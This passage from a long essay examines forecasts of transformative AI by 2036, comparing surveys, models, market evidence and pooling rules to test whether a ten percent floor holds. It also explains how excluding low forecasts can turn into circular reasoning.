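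Karvetski and colleagues (2022) analysed written explanations from geopolitical forecasting tournaments and found that the best forecasters weighed opposing considerations more and compared events with similar past cases more often. This is a correlation, and good forecasters may simply write better explanations. The tournaments also had short-range questions, so the finding only modestly supports preferring a well-explained forecast of AGI.

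### The unpublished basis of the 2016 estimate

Muehlhauser's guide twice cites Karnofsky's 2016 estimate as a good example, once because Karnofsky stated his confidence in numbers and once because he admitted that his view rested on "a large number of undocumented conversations" and that he couldn't realistically aim to be highly convincing. Muehlhauser wrote that when an author can't share much of the reasoning, the most transparent thing to do is to say so.

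Karnofsky also told readers which parts of his argument they could check. They could look up surveys and trends, and confirm the recent progress in deep learning. For example, the best error rate on a well-known image-recognition test fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015, compared with 5.1 percent for a trained human. But readers couldn't check his advisers' list of unsolved problems, because he reported only that the list was not clearly long, that many of the problems might have overlapping solutions, and that none clearly required decades of trial and error or further study of the brain.

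He thought publishing the list wouldn't have settled much, because outsiders would have struggled to judge whether the advisers had chosen the right problems. He trusted the advisers because he had spent a lot of time with them. He believed they were strong researchers who had sensible views about what would be difficult for AI and reported their colleagues' opinions accurately. As far as he could see, an outsider could reach the same view only by forming equally trusting relationships with such people or becoming an expert.

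He did name one of the problems, unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), and warned that it might prove very difficult and slow progress dramatically. Language models later learned a great deal from unlabelled text, so that obstacle turned out to be smaller than it might have been. Readers can check this warning against events because he named the problem, but they can't check the problems he didn't name.

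Karnofsky's 2016 estimate passes a transparency test that requires only honesty about what the author can't share. But so would a forecaster who wrote that they had an inexplicable feeling that the chance was 2 percent. A test that excludes anything has to require enough information for readers to assess the reasoning, and by Karnofsky's own account his estimate doesn't provide it. Muehlhauser's guide was meant to help readers decide how much weight to give an analysis. By that standard, the estimate deserves as much weight as the judgment of Karnofsky and his advisers.

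Karnofsky expected more argument from people who thought advanced AI was remote. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had suggested that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, if ever. Karnofsky found that plausible for some forms of AI but couldn't find systematic arguments for it. He had better reasons to give it little weight, because Ng had made only a brief public remark and many other researchers disagreed. Still, an outsider in 2016 could have similarly complained that Karnofsky's own ten percent estimate lacked arguments.

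His organisation had practical reasons for publishing less. Open Philanthropy's *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* explains that it no longer aimed to share nearly all of its thinking. That level of openness suited GiveWell, which makes recommendations to the public and offers its transparency as a reason to follow them, but Open Philanthropy's main job was to give money away effectively. Publishing less is sensible for a grant-maker. However, anyone who uses its ten percent figure to persuade the public is asking for the kind of trust that GiveWell tries to earn with its endnotes.

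### Two wordings in one survey

AI Impacts publishes the definitions and anonymised answers from its surveys of researchers, so outsiders can redo the analysis. But they can't see why a respondent chose 2040 rather than 2090. In 2016, Karnofsky suspected that people answered such surveys off the cuff. He thought this could make researchers' forecasts too late, if they overlooked how fast money and people were entering the field, or too early, if they were too optimistic about problems outside their own specialty.

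The clearest sign of trouble is that two similar questions get very different answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which one group of respondents forecast when machines could do every task and a smaller group forecast when they could do every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, the answers should have been close.

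The survey's combined forecast reached 10 percent in 2027 for every task, but only in 2037 for every occupation. Whether the survey supports a 10 percent chance by 2036 therefore depends on which question is used. The forecast for occupations falls just short. The forecast for tasks reaches 50 percent in 2047, which implies about 31 percent by 2036 if the chance per year is constant between 2027 and 2047.

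The gap has appeared in every round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first round, gave a 50 percent chance of automating all occupations within 122 years and a 10 percent chance within 20 years, or by 2036 counting from 2016.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
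| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from AI Impacts' survey *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and about 10 percent of recipients answered. The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journal that AI Impacts drew its list from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when published.

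The new 50 percent date for occupations is 2098, 18 years earlier than the 2023 estimate, but the 10 percent date may not have moved with it. Between 2016 and 2023, the 50 percent date moved 22 years earlier while the 10 percent date moved one year later.

Grace and colleagues don't know why answers about tasks and occupations differ. People answering about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. They may also have thought more about physical work, or answered about adoption despite the instructions. Only people answering about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their answers leave out the risk of a war or other disaster that stops research.

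The jobs respondents named are one of the few signs of their reasoning. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, the respondents' own field, with 91 answers, compared with 77 for the sciences and 56 for health care. Respondents may know best how hard their own work is to automate, or they may find it easier to see the difficulties in their own jobs than in other people's.

Forecasts also depend on the form in which people answer. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. For machines that can do every task, people who gave probabilities reached 50 percent after 34 years, while people who gave years reached it after 17. The researchers don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. The difference was even larger in an earlier survey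 by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 percent when asked for a percentage, but at one in 15 million when asked for a one-in-some-number chance and given examples of rare events such as lightning strikes.

The question about automating tasks avoids the influence of a few chosen jobs. The question about automating occupations is closer to what Karnofsky wanted, because respondents had to think about particular cases before giving an overall date. Both questions concern a more demanding milestone than transformative AI, so a probability just under 10 percent for automating every occupation is compatible with one above 10 percent for transformative AI.

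An admission rule should accept both wordings, and anyone who cites one should have to report the other. Nothing yet shows that either is more accurate, so it is too easy to choose the one with the more convenient answer. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found evidence that people have reported the task figures far more widely than the occupation figures. Its reanalysis of the 2023 answers combined the two questions and found a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. If the chance per year is constant from the end of 2023, that implies about 11 percent by the end of 2036. If it starts low and rises, the figure could easily be below 10 percent.

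### A share of votes reported as a probability

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute showed its expert panel three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labeled slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked the experts to predict what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each description as the best match. On average, they predicted that 23 percent would choose rapid progress. The institute originally announced this as a 23 percent chance that the rapid scenario would happen.

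An expected share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Let *q* be the probability of rapid progress, *s* the share of panelists who would recognise it as rapid if it happened, and *t* the share who would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. Then

*expected share = s × q + t × (1 − q)*

If panelists always agree, *s* is 1 and *t* is 0, so an expected share of 23 percent means a 23 percent probability. If *s* is 0.8 and *t* is 0.1, the same share means a probability of about 19 percent. If panelists disagree more, so that *s* is 0.6 and *t* is 0.2, the probability is about 8 percent.

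A reader found the mistake because the institute had printed the question in its report. In November 2025 he had first complained about a different problem, that even the slow scenario described AI that could do many of the jobs of a competent human assistant, so respondents had no option for less progress than that. He then noticed that respondents would give the same answer whether they were 51 percent or 99 percent sure that 30 percent of panelists would choose a scenario. One of the report's authors at first defended calling the results probabilities and offered only to add that each scenario was the "best matching" one. By early December the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The reader gave much of the credit to a pseudonymous critic, titotal, who also published a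 full explanation of the error.

Comparing the question with the headline was enough to find this error, without any special knowledge of AI. But readers couldn't get the missing probabilities from the published wording, because the institute had never asked for them. The wording also didn't show how people had understood the scenarios. The reader thought the slow scenario described something close to AGI, while some of the people the institute had heard from thought AI had already reached it.

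Transparent reasoning matters when experts disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and another quarter gave 30 percent. Unless the experts explain their reasons, a reader can't tell how much of that difference comes from their views about AI and how much from their views about what would count as AI solving the problem.

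### Market prices

Financial markets combine the judgments of many well-informed people who lose money when they are wrong, but none of those people has to explain a trade. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, to work out what markets expected from AI. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers then have to offer higher rates. In a standard model, where *ρ* measures impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer,

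*real interest rate = ρ + γ × g*

With *ρ* at 1 percent and *γ* at 1, growth of 2 percent a year implies a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. A yearly risk of extinction would add to these rates. Long-term real rates were low, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within the next thirty years.

The argument works much better against a high probability than against ten percent. Suppose there is a probability *p* that, before a bond repays its holder in *T* years, AI will have made the money almost worthless to them, through either enormous wealth or extinction. That lowers the bond's price by a fraction *p* and raises its annual return by about

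*ln(1 / (1 − p)) / T*

For a ten-year bond, a 50 percent chance adds about 6.9 percentage points a year to the real interest rate. A 10 percent chance adds 1.05 points, and Davidson's 8 percent would add 0.83. Government borrowing or an ageing population could easily move real rates by more than the 0.2-point difference between the last two. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may also save more, which pushes rates down. Readers can't tell from a bond price which of these factors investors considered, or whether they thought about AI at all.

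Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set out their own reasoning clearly enough for readers to dispute every step. A transparency rule could therefore accept their argument while excluding a bare appeal to market expectations.

### Probabilities as a basis for policy

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can justify a probability by counting past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate the path of an asteroid. For extinction caused by AI, Kapoor and Narayanan found neither a suitable set of past cases nor an adequate theory. The estimates therefore rest on the forecaster's judgment, which looks more precise than it is when expressed as a number. In their view, a government that restricts what people may do owes them a better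 justification.

Much of the argument about extinction also applies to the arrival of transformative AI. Karnofsky argued in 2016 that such a change would have precedents, since the agricultural and industrial revolutions both happened within the past 10,000 years, and the latter within the past 300. Those precedents make the idea less outlandish, but they don't justify a ten percent forecast. Two revolutions in 10,000 years would imply a chance of about 0.4 percent in any twenty-year period, and one in 300 years about 6 percent. To go higher, a forecaster needs evidence about AI itself, or about how earlier revolutions sped up innovation.

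Karnofsky had also anticipated and answered part of the objection about judgment. He agreed that failing to prove a probability is very low is no reason to call it reasonably high. But he thought his own figure was different because it came from a long investigation, not just a wish to avoid overconfidence. He also thought ten percent was large enough for him to distinguish from lower probabilities, whereas one in a million might not have been.

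Doing nothing about transformative AI also relies on a judgment about how likely it is, but a government can often act without settling on a number. Requiring companies to report serious AI accidents could be worthwhile whether the chance of transformative AI by 2036 is 2 percent or 30. A costly restriction that makes sense only if the chance is above ten percent is harder to justify. Open Philanthropy could spend its own money based on private conversations, but a legislature would have to explain the restriction to people who never heard them.

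## What each criterion does to the ten percent figure

To compare the four tests, we need to apply them to the same list of methods, using each method's probability for the same year. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) gives a probability of AGI by the end of 2036. Most other forecasters chose different years, so their figures need interpolation.

### Ten forecasts for 2036

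Two of the entries are forecasts that AI will arrive soon. Epoch AI's Direct Approach has a median of 2036 with its default inputs, according to Hadshar. Kokotajlo's probability distribution, which Ord reproduced in his essay for Forethought, is more recent, but it is a personal forecast and not the output of a model.

| Method | Made in | Milestone | By 2036 | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
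| Chain of ten conditions | 2023 | AI does nearly all valuable work at human cost, on a large scale | under 0.4% | Its figure for 2043 is 0.4% |
| 2022 superforecasters | 2022 | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | about 7% | Interpolated; superseded |
| Semi-informative priors | 2021 | AI can do virtually any cognitive task | 8% | Stated |
| Researcher survey, occupations | 2023 | Machines could do every occupation | about 9% | Interpolated from 10% by 2037; superseded |
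| 2026 expert panel | 2026 | AI outperforms leading professionals in all non-physical occupations | about 15% | Interpolated from about 20% by 2039 |
| Biological anchors | 2020 | Someone can afford the computation for transformative AI | 18% | Cotra's best guess; superseded |
| Researcher survey, tasks | 2023 | Machines could do every task | about 31% | Interpolated; superseded |
| Cotra's updated forecast | 2022 | Transformative AI | about 36% | Interpolated from 15% by 2030 and 50% by 2040 |
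| Direct Approach | 2023 | Transformative AI | about 50% | Its median year is 2036 |
| Kokotajlo's forecast | 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 76% | Sum of three presidential terms |

The milestones differ, and most are harder to reach than transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense.

The superforecasters' 7 percent comes from a straight line between their figures for 2030 and 2050. The panel's figure is less reliable because it rests on a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, which the panel never forecast directly. That 20 percent is implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey and is the product of two medians, one for the chance of AGI before 2100 and one for the chance that it arrives by 2039 if it does come. The product of the medians can differ from the median of each panelist's own product. Suppose three panelists gave 80 and 10 percent, 60 and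 25 percent, and 90 and 60 percent. The medians would multiply to 20 percent, but the panelists' own products would be 8, 15 and 54 percent, with a median of 15.

Newer forecasts from the same sources have replaced four of the ten. Cotra updated her forecast in 2022, and the superforecasters surveyed in 2026 expect AGI much earlier than those of 2022 did. The researcher survey has a newer round, and Portfolio reports that the 50 percent date for every task has moved closer again. A change of wording can't explain much of the trend since 2016, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical from round to round. If the 10 percent date for tasks is still 2027, the new median would raise the 31 percent in the table to about 37 percent. The figure for occupations could now be above or below 10 percent.

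The other forecasts from 2021 to 2023 are also old, though nobody has formally replaced them. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the best AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they could complete only tasks that took seconds. The paper also cites tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. But updating a forecast can also lower it, since the calendar-year version of Davidson's prior falls with each further year without AGI.

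### One test at a time

The next table weights every admitted method equally and uses 0.4 percent for the chain's figure. The log-odds average is the same as the geometric mean of odds.

| Test | Methods admitted | Lowest figure | Plain average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | All ten | under 0.4% | 25% | 16% |
| Past accuracy | 2022 superforecasters, 2026 panel, Kokotajlo | 7% | 33% | 26% |
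| Independence | 2022 superforecasters, 2026 panel, both survey wordings | 7% | 16% | 13% |
| Explicit assumptions | Chain, semi-informative priors, biological anchors, Direct Approach | under 0.4% | 19% | 9% |
| Transparent reasoning | The same four models, Cotra's update, Kokotajlo | under 0.4% | 31% | 18% |
| All four | None, or the chain alone | none, or under 0.4% | none, or under 0.4% | none, or under 0.4% |

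Under each criterion, at least one surviving method gives a figure below ten percent. The pooled figure usually stays above ten percent, but several of the decisions to admit a method are debatable, and some of them determine whether it does.

No method would pass a strict test of past accuracy, because no forecast of AGI has come true. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The table uses a looser test, which admits people with a measured record on shorter-range questions. This test excludes the models, which have no such record, and the researcher survey, which has a poor one. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a career advice organisation, notes that in 2022 the surveyed researchers expected AI to write simple Python code only around 2027, though AI could do it by 2024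 at the latest.

Kokotajlo's 76 percent accounts for most of the pooled figure under this test. His group graded its own predictions in *AI 2027*, and a reader who doesn't accept that as a record is left with 7 and 15 percent. Their average is 11 percent, or 10 percent if the log-odds are averaged instead.

The same test might also admit the lowest forecast in the table, which comes from the chain Ted Sanders built with Ari Allyn-Feuer. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Sanders reports that he finished 15th in a technology forecasting tournament with about 10,000 entrants, most of them inactive, and first of about 1,000 in a contest on the size of the US economy. He also won about $4,200 in a 2022 tournament on existential risks, apparently the one that produced the superforecasters' 7 percent. Allyn-Feuer warned in print in January 2020 that the new coronavirus might kill tens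 of millions of people. Both men chose their own examples, and Allyn-Feuer admits that some of his other predictions did worse. Still, Sanders's contest results are better evidence of general forecasting skill than most people in this debate can offer. If his record counts in favour of his model, adding the chain to the three admitted forecasts lowers the plain average to 25 percent and the log-odds average to 10 percent.

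The independence test excludes forecasts by people who work in or close to organisations where short timelines are common. That removes both of Cotra's forecasts, Kokotajlo's, Davidson's, and the Direct Approach, which shares much of its structure with Cotra's model. Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy, and his acknowledgements thank Cotra, Karnofsky, Ord and Katja Grace, who led the researcher survey. So the people behind four of the other nine forecasts had commented on his report.

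The chain is harder to classify. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest, and Sanders worked at OpenAI, but their conclusion wasn't what either connection would lead a reader to expect. They quote the contest's judges as giving probabilities of AGI by 2043 that ranged from about 10 to 45 percent. A judge who gave about 10 percent by 2043 would presumably have given less by 2036, so even a panel chosen by Open Philanthropy seems to have included someone whose estimate was below the floor under this strict definition of AGI.

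Four forecasts pass the independence test, and two of them come from a single survey. AI Impacts combined the survey's two wordings in a reanalysis that implies about 11 percent by 2036. Replacing the two survey forecasts with that figure gives a pooled probability of 11 percent by either the plain average or log-odds. Using only the occupations wording gives 10.3 percent by the plain average and 9.9 percent by log-odds. The superforecasters also weren't independent of one another. Hadshar reports that the spread of their estimates on the Bostrom question shrank by 42 percent during the tournament, while the spread among the five AI experts roughly tripled.

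Four models meet the requirement for explicit assumptions, and their estimates range from under 0.4 to 50 percent. Their plain average is 19 percent and their log-odds average is 9 percent, so whether the pooled figure reaches ten percent depends on how the reader combines them. It also depends on the inputs. With the superforecasters' inputs, the biological anchors estimate falls to about 8 percent, and according to Hadshar the median of the Direct Approach moves from 2036 to 2065. That version of the Direct Approach gives 38 percent by 2050, which implies about 18 percent by 2036 if the probability rises in a straight line from zero at the end of 2023. With these two lower estimates, the four models average 9 percent, or 5 percent by log-odds.

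That result deserves less weight because the later median again comes mainly from the superforecasters' low forecasts of training spending. They expected spending to grow by 6 to 11 percent a year, while Epoch AI's defaults are 34 to 91 percent.

Two personal forecasts with published reasons also pass the transparency test. Epoch AI notes that Cotra's update came partly from a lower bar for what counts as transformative AI and partly from more confidence that scaling up deep learning would reach it. Ord praises Kokotajlo for publishing distributions for several levels of AI. The table leaves out the survey, the panel and the 2022 superforecasters, because summaries of many people's arguments don't explain the median. The superforecasters' answers were also hard to reconcile. About 26 percent put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50 percent or higher, but about 38 percent agreed that it would arrive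 by the end of 2072.

No method passes all four tests if they are applied strictly. The claim that every surviving method gives at least ten percent is then true only because there are no surviving methods, and the claim that every one gives less than one percent is true for the same reason. Applied leniently, the tests leave the chain, which has explicit inputs and a long explanation of each. One of the two people behind it has a good contest record, and its conclusion contradicts the views of the people who ran the contest. Neither result helps anyone who hopes that strict standards will protect the ten percent floor.

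Selecting forecasts by age supports the floor more than any of the four tests does. Only the panel and Kokotajlo made their forecasts in 2026, at 15 and 76 percent, so a rule that admitted only this year's forecasts would keep the floor on both readings. But two forecasts are little evidence, and the rule would also admit the chain if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recalculated it this year and got a similar answer.

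### Weights and pooling rules

Instead of rejecting a method, a reader can give it less weight. That can't rescue the claim that every credible method gives ten percent or more, but it does change the pooled figure, by an amount that depends on the pooling rule. For probabilities *pᵢ* with weights *wᵢ*, this formula gives the log-odds average *P*:

*ln(P / (1 − P)) = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))*

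Suppose the high methods average 25 percent and the low ones 4 percent, and the low ones hold a share *w* of the weight. The plain average falls below ten when

*25 − 21w < 10*

which requires *w* to be more than about 71 percent. With log-odds, about 53 percent is enough. If the low methods hold 60 percent of the weight, the plain average is 12.4 percent and the log-odds average is 8.7, so two people who agree about every method and every weight can still disagree about the floor.

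The gap between the rules widens as the low methods become more confident.

| Low methods give | Weight needed to bring the plain average under 10% | Weight needed with log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 88% | 82% |
| 4% | 71% | 53% |
| 0.4% | 61% | 25% |
| 0.04% | 60% | 16% |

With a plain average, a method that gives almost no chance can lower the pooled figure by at most its share of the weight, so a method with a quarter of the weight removes at most a quarter. With log-odds, each further tenfold drop in the method's probability lowers the result again, and a method that gives exactly zero makes the pooled figure zero however little weight it has. Removing the chain from the four explicit models raises their plain average from 19 to 25 percent, but their log-odds average from 9 to 21 percent. An admission rule therefore matters much more to someone who averages log-odds.

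The right rule depends on what the numbers represent. If Davidson, Cotra and Kokotajlo each gave a personal forecast after weighing everything they knew, the log-odds average would be a reasonable way to combine them, because a very low or very high probability from a careful person suggests strong evidence. The chain's 0.4 percent, however, assumes that the ten conditions are the right ones and the probabilities are about right, with no allowance for a mistake in the model itself. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a framework which multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, though they think theirs is fair. A reader who thinks that framework has a 30 percent chance of being right should give its result 30 percent of the weight in a plain average.

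### How published reviews have chosen

Epoch AI made the same distinction in its 2023 review. For models it used a weighted plain average, on the reasoning that

*P(AGI) = P(assumptions 1) × P(AGI | assumptions 1) + P(assumptions 2) × P(AGI | assumptions 2) + …*

For personal and group judgments it averaged log-odds. The formula for models is exact only if one set of assumptions is true and the rest are false. Davidson's and Cotra's assumptions could both be true, since his model gives a starting probability and hers offers evidence that might change it. Even so, the formula suits models better than averaging log-odds.

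Linear interpolation between the models' figures for 2030 and 2050 shows that the staff's average weights raised the combined estimate for 2036 above what equal weights would give. With the average weights, the five models give about 13 percent by 2036 if their probabilities are averaged, or 11 percent if their log-odds are averaged. With equal weights, they would give 9 and 8 percent. Averaging the probabilities with each of the eight staff members' own weights gives results from 8 to 17 percent, and seven of the eight are above 10. The exception is the result for the person who gave biological anchors a weight of only 0.14.

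The judgments gave much higher figures, with a pooled 25 percent by 2030 and 57 percent by 2050, which puts 2036 at roughly 35 percent. These are unlikely to be separate evidence. A commenter on *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence* assumed that the Metaculus forecast already accounted for the models and other people's forecasts, and Epoch AI reported that Samotsvety's timelines had shortened largely because its members had moved from base rates towards models of AI progress. A fitted curve can also differ widely from what a forecaster said. Karnofsky had said "more than a 10% chance" by 2036, but Epoch AI fitted a curve to his figures for 2060 and 2100 and got 24 percent by 2030, while warning that the curve would miss important parts of his view.

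80,000 Hours reviewed forecasts from five groups without assigning them numerical weights. Its summary lists the year by which each group saw a 25 percent chance of AGI: 2026 for the leaders of AI companies, 2027 for Metaculus, about 2029 for Samotsvety, about 2032 for published AI researchers and 2047 for the 2022 superforecasters. Some of these dates are old, and by February 2026 the Metaculus date had moved from 2027 to 2029. The review found grounds for excluding every group, including company leaders' incentive to hype their work and the superforecasters' predictions about training computation, which had already proved wrong. It still gave "some weight" to all five and concluded that AGI before 2030 was a realistic possibility, though many experts expected it much later.

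It defended this with an analogy. If 30 percent of experts say an aeroplane will explode and 70 percent say it won't, passengers shouldn't ignore the warning because the experts disagree. The same reasoning underlies a plain average, which gives a worried minority its full share of the weight however confident the majority is. The analogy works only if the 30 percent are about as reliable as the rest and reached their view independently. It also supports taking precautions better than it supports any particular probability.

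*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, advised governments to plan for several scenarios and did not endorse any forecast. It also advised them to decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider, such as AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks, or the automation of more than half of AI research. A planner who follows this advice doesn't need a pooled figure, but still has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to prepare for.

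In his essay for Forethought, Ord argued that lasting disagreement among well-informed people should leave everyone with a broad distribution, because anyone with a narrow one has to assume that equally capable people who disagree are almost certainly wrong. He thought a reader "could do a lot worse" than mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, which amounts to averaging their distributions equally. His own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years, with about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years. A straight line between those points gives about 40 percent by the end of 2036.

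None of Ord's three forecasters is as sceptical as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. The essay's example of long timelines is Erdil, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Adding more sceptical methods wouldn't bring Ord's estimate near the ten percent floor unless they received most of the weight. If methods averaging 4 percent received a fifth of the weight, his estimate would fall from 40 percent to about 33 percent using a plain average, or 28 percent using log-odds. To bring it below ten percent, they would need about 83 percent of the weight using a plain average, or 65 percent using log-odds.

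## Whether excluding low forecasts is principled or circular

Anyone can get a set of forecasts to agree on at least a ten percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 by excluding the ones that give less. Agreement reached that way is worthless as evidence. For the agreement to count as evidence, the reason for excluding a forecast must apply whatever number the forecast gave.

### Four ways to argue in a circle

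The most obvious mistake is to reject a method because its answer looks too low. Someone who believes that every credible method gives at least ten percent might see Davidson's 8 percent and conclude that his method isn't credible. They could dismiss every later low forecast the same way, so nothing could count against their belief. Karnofsky avoided this mistake in 2016 when he reported finding no solid justification for a lower figure, because he was describing a search that could have found one. But people make it if they repeat his remark today as a rule about which methods are credible.

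It is also circular to set a model's inputs so that its answer looks reasonable. Davidson sometimes did this. In his report for Open Philanthropy, he wrote that he used judgments about a reasonable probability of AGI to constrain his inputs, trying to reach "reflective equilibrium". Philosophers use that term for adjusting general principles and particular judgments to each other until they fit. The version of his model that counts calendar years shows how much room there is for this. With a first-trial probability of 1/*X*, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 simplifies to

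*P = 16 / (X + 79)*

A forecaster who already has a probability in mind can therefore work backwards:

*X = 16 / P − 79*

A forecaster who feels that 5 percent is about right needs a first-trial probability of 1/241, and one who prefers 2 percent needs 1/721. Both fractions fall inside the range Davidson favoured, and both sound about as reasonable as his 1/300. But if a forecaster chose 1/241 in order to get 5 percent, the model's output would just be the forecaster's own opinion.

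Davidson had other grounds for his inputs, mainly the history of other ambitious projects. He also asked whether his approach would have absurd consequences for other technologies, and that test isn't circular because it doesn't depend on how likely AGI seems. His sense of what was plausible also led him to reject a high answer, the 20 percent that Laplace's rule gives. Without any such adjustment, his estimate might have been higher or lower than 8 percent.

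A third kind of circularity comes from choosing criteria after seeing whom they exclude, even though each criterion may be sensible by itself. Four optional tests make sixteen possible rules. Applying just five of those rules to the same ten forecasts and averaging the log-odds gave pooled figures from 9 to 26 percent. A person who tries several rules and reports one can get almost any answer in that range. This doesn't require dishonesty, since people look harder for faults in forecasts they already doubt. For example, someone might set aside surveys of AI researchers because publishing papers is a different skill from forecasting, and then quote the heads of AI companies, even though they didn't get their jobs by forecasting either.

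A criterion can presuppose fast progress. For example, a rule that admits only models in which AI greatly speeds up AI research assumes that the speed-up will be large, but its size is one of the main things forecasters disagree about. A fair rule could ensure completeness by asking every forecaster to state and defend a figure for the speed-up, even if the figure is zero. Conversely, a rule that admits only forecasts based on how often similar things have happened before presupposes that AI will develop like earlier technologies.

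### When a strange answer discredits a method

People reasonably judge instruments by their readings. If a thermometer in a warm kitchen shows −40 degrees, we can conclude that it's broken without opening it up. The philosopher Adam Elga made the same point about people in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006). He would accept his local weather forecaster's view that it will snow tomorrow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy.

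It is sometimes right to reject a forecast because of its answer, but how strange an answer is depends on how much the person judging it already knows. People have long experience of what falls from the sky, so they can reject a forecast of falling eggplants. Nobody has comparable experience of AGI arriving or failing to arrive, and a forecast of 8 percent is not strange to someone whose own estimate is 10 percent.

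Elga also discussed two friends splitting the bill for a modest dinner. One works out a share of $28 and the other $280. The first friend can reasonably trust the $28, because even before doing the sum they would have expected to be right if the other's answer struck them as insane. But if the second friend finds $28 just as insane, and each was wrong in about half of their earlier disputes of this kind, neither should be more confident than the other.

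Disagreements about AI timelines are often like this second version. Someone who expects AGI within five years may find Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure of under 1 percent by 2043 absurd, and they may find the five-year forecast absurd too. That feeling would be evidence if it had usually been right in the past. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters considered an AI gold medal at the mathematics olympiad very unlikely, so a strong sense that fast progress is absurd has misled good forecasters. Optimism about technology has misled them too, as the forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture showed.

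### Trusting a method less without ignoring it

An unexpected answer can justify both trusting a method less and changing one's mind. Suppose a method has a 50 percent chance of being reliable. If it's reliable, it gives a low forecast 10 percent of the time when transformative AI is coming by 2036 and 90 percent of the time when it isn't. If it's unreliable, it gives a low forecast half the time in either case. A reader who thinks transformative AI is 80 percent likely by 2036 then learns that the method has given a low forecast. This could have happened in four ways.

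| Method | Transformative AI by 2036 | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Yes | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Reliable | No | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Unreliable | Yes | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Unreliable | No | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.05 |

The four probabilities add up to 0.38. The cases where the method is reliable make up 0.13 of that total, so the reader should now think it about 34 percent likely to be reliable, down from 50. The cases where transformative AI is coming make up 0.24, so the reader's probability of that should fall from 80 to about 63 percent. The reader is right to be more suspicious of the method but would be wrong to stay at 80 percent.

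A reader who starts at 30 percent should react to the same answer by trusting the method more. Its chance of being reliable rises to about 57 percent, and the probability of transformative AI falls to about 16 percent. The two readers agreed about the method beforehand and now disagree about it, without either having made a mistake. In this example, anyone who starts above 50 percent should trust the method less after a low answer, and anyone who starts below 50 percent should trust it more. But the low answer has the same effect on everyone's odds:

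*odds after = odds before × 3/7*

A reader can easily count their surprise at a low answer twice. Suppose the reader at 80 percent cuts the method's reliability to 34 percent because its answer was low, and then uses that 34 percent to decide how much weight to give the answer. They will end up at about 70 percent, because they have used the low answer both to discredit the method and to discount the result. The correct calculation starts from the reliability the reader gave the method before seeing the answer. Throwing out the method is a more extreme version of the same error and leaves the reader at 80 percent.

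The error grows when several methods give low answers. Suppose three such methods have unrelated errors. A reader who excludes each one as it arrives will stay at 80 percent, while a reader who takes each answer into account will fall to 63, then 42, then 24 percent, and will then think each method about 53 percent likely to be reliable. The three low answers support one another, so the first method regains the trust it lost when its answer was the only low one, but a reader who has already excluded it will not notice this.

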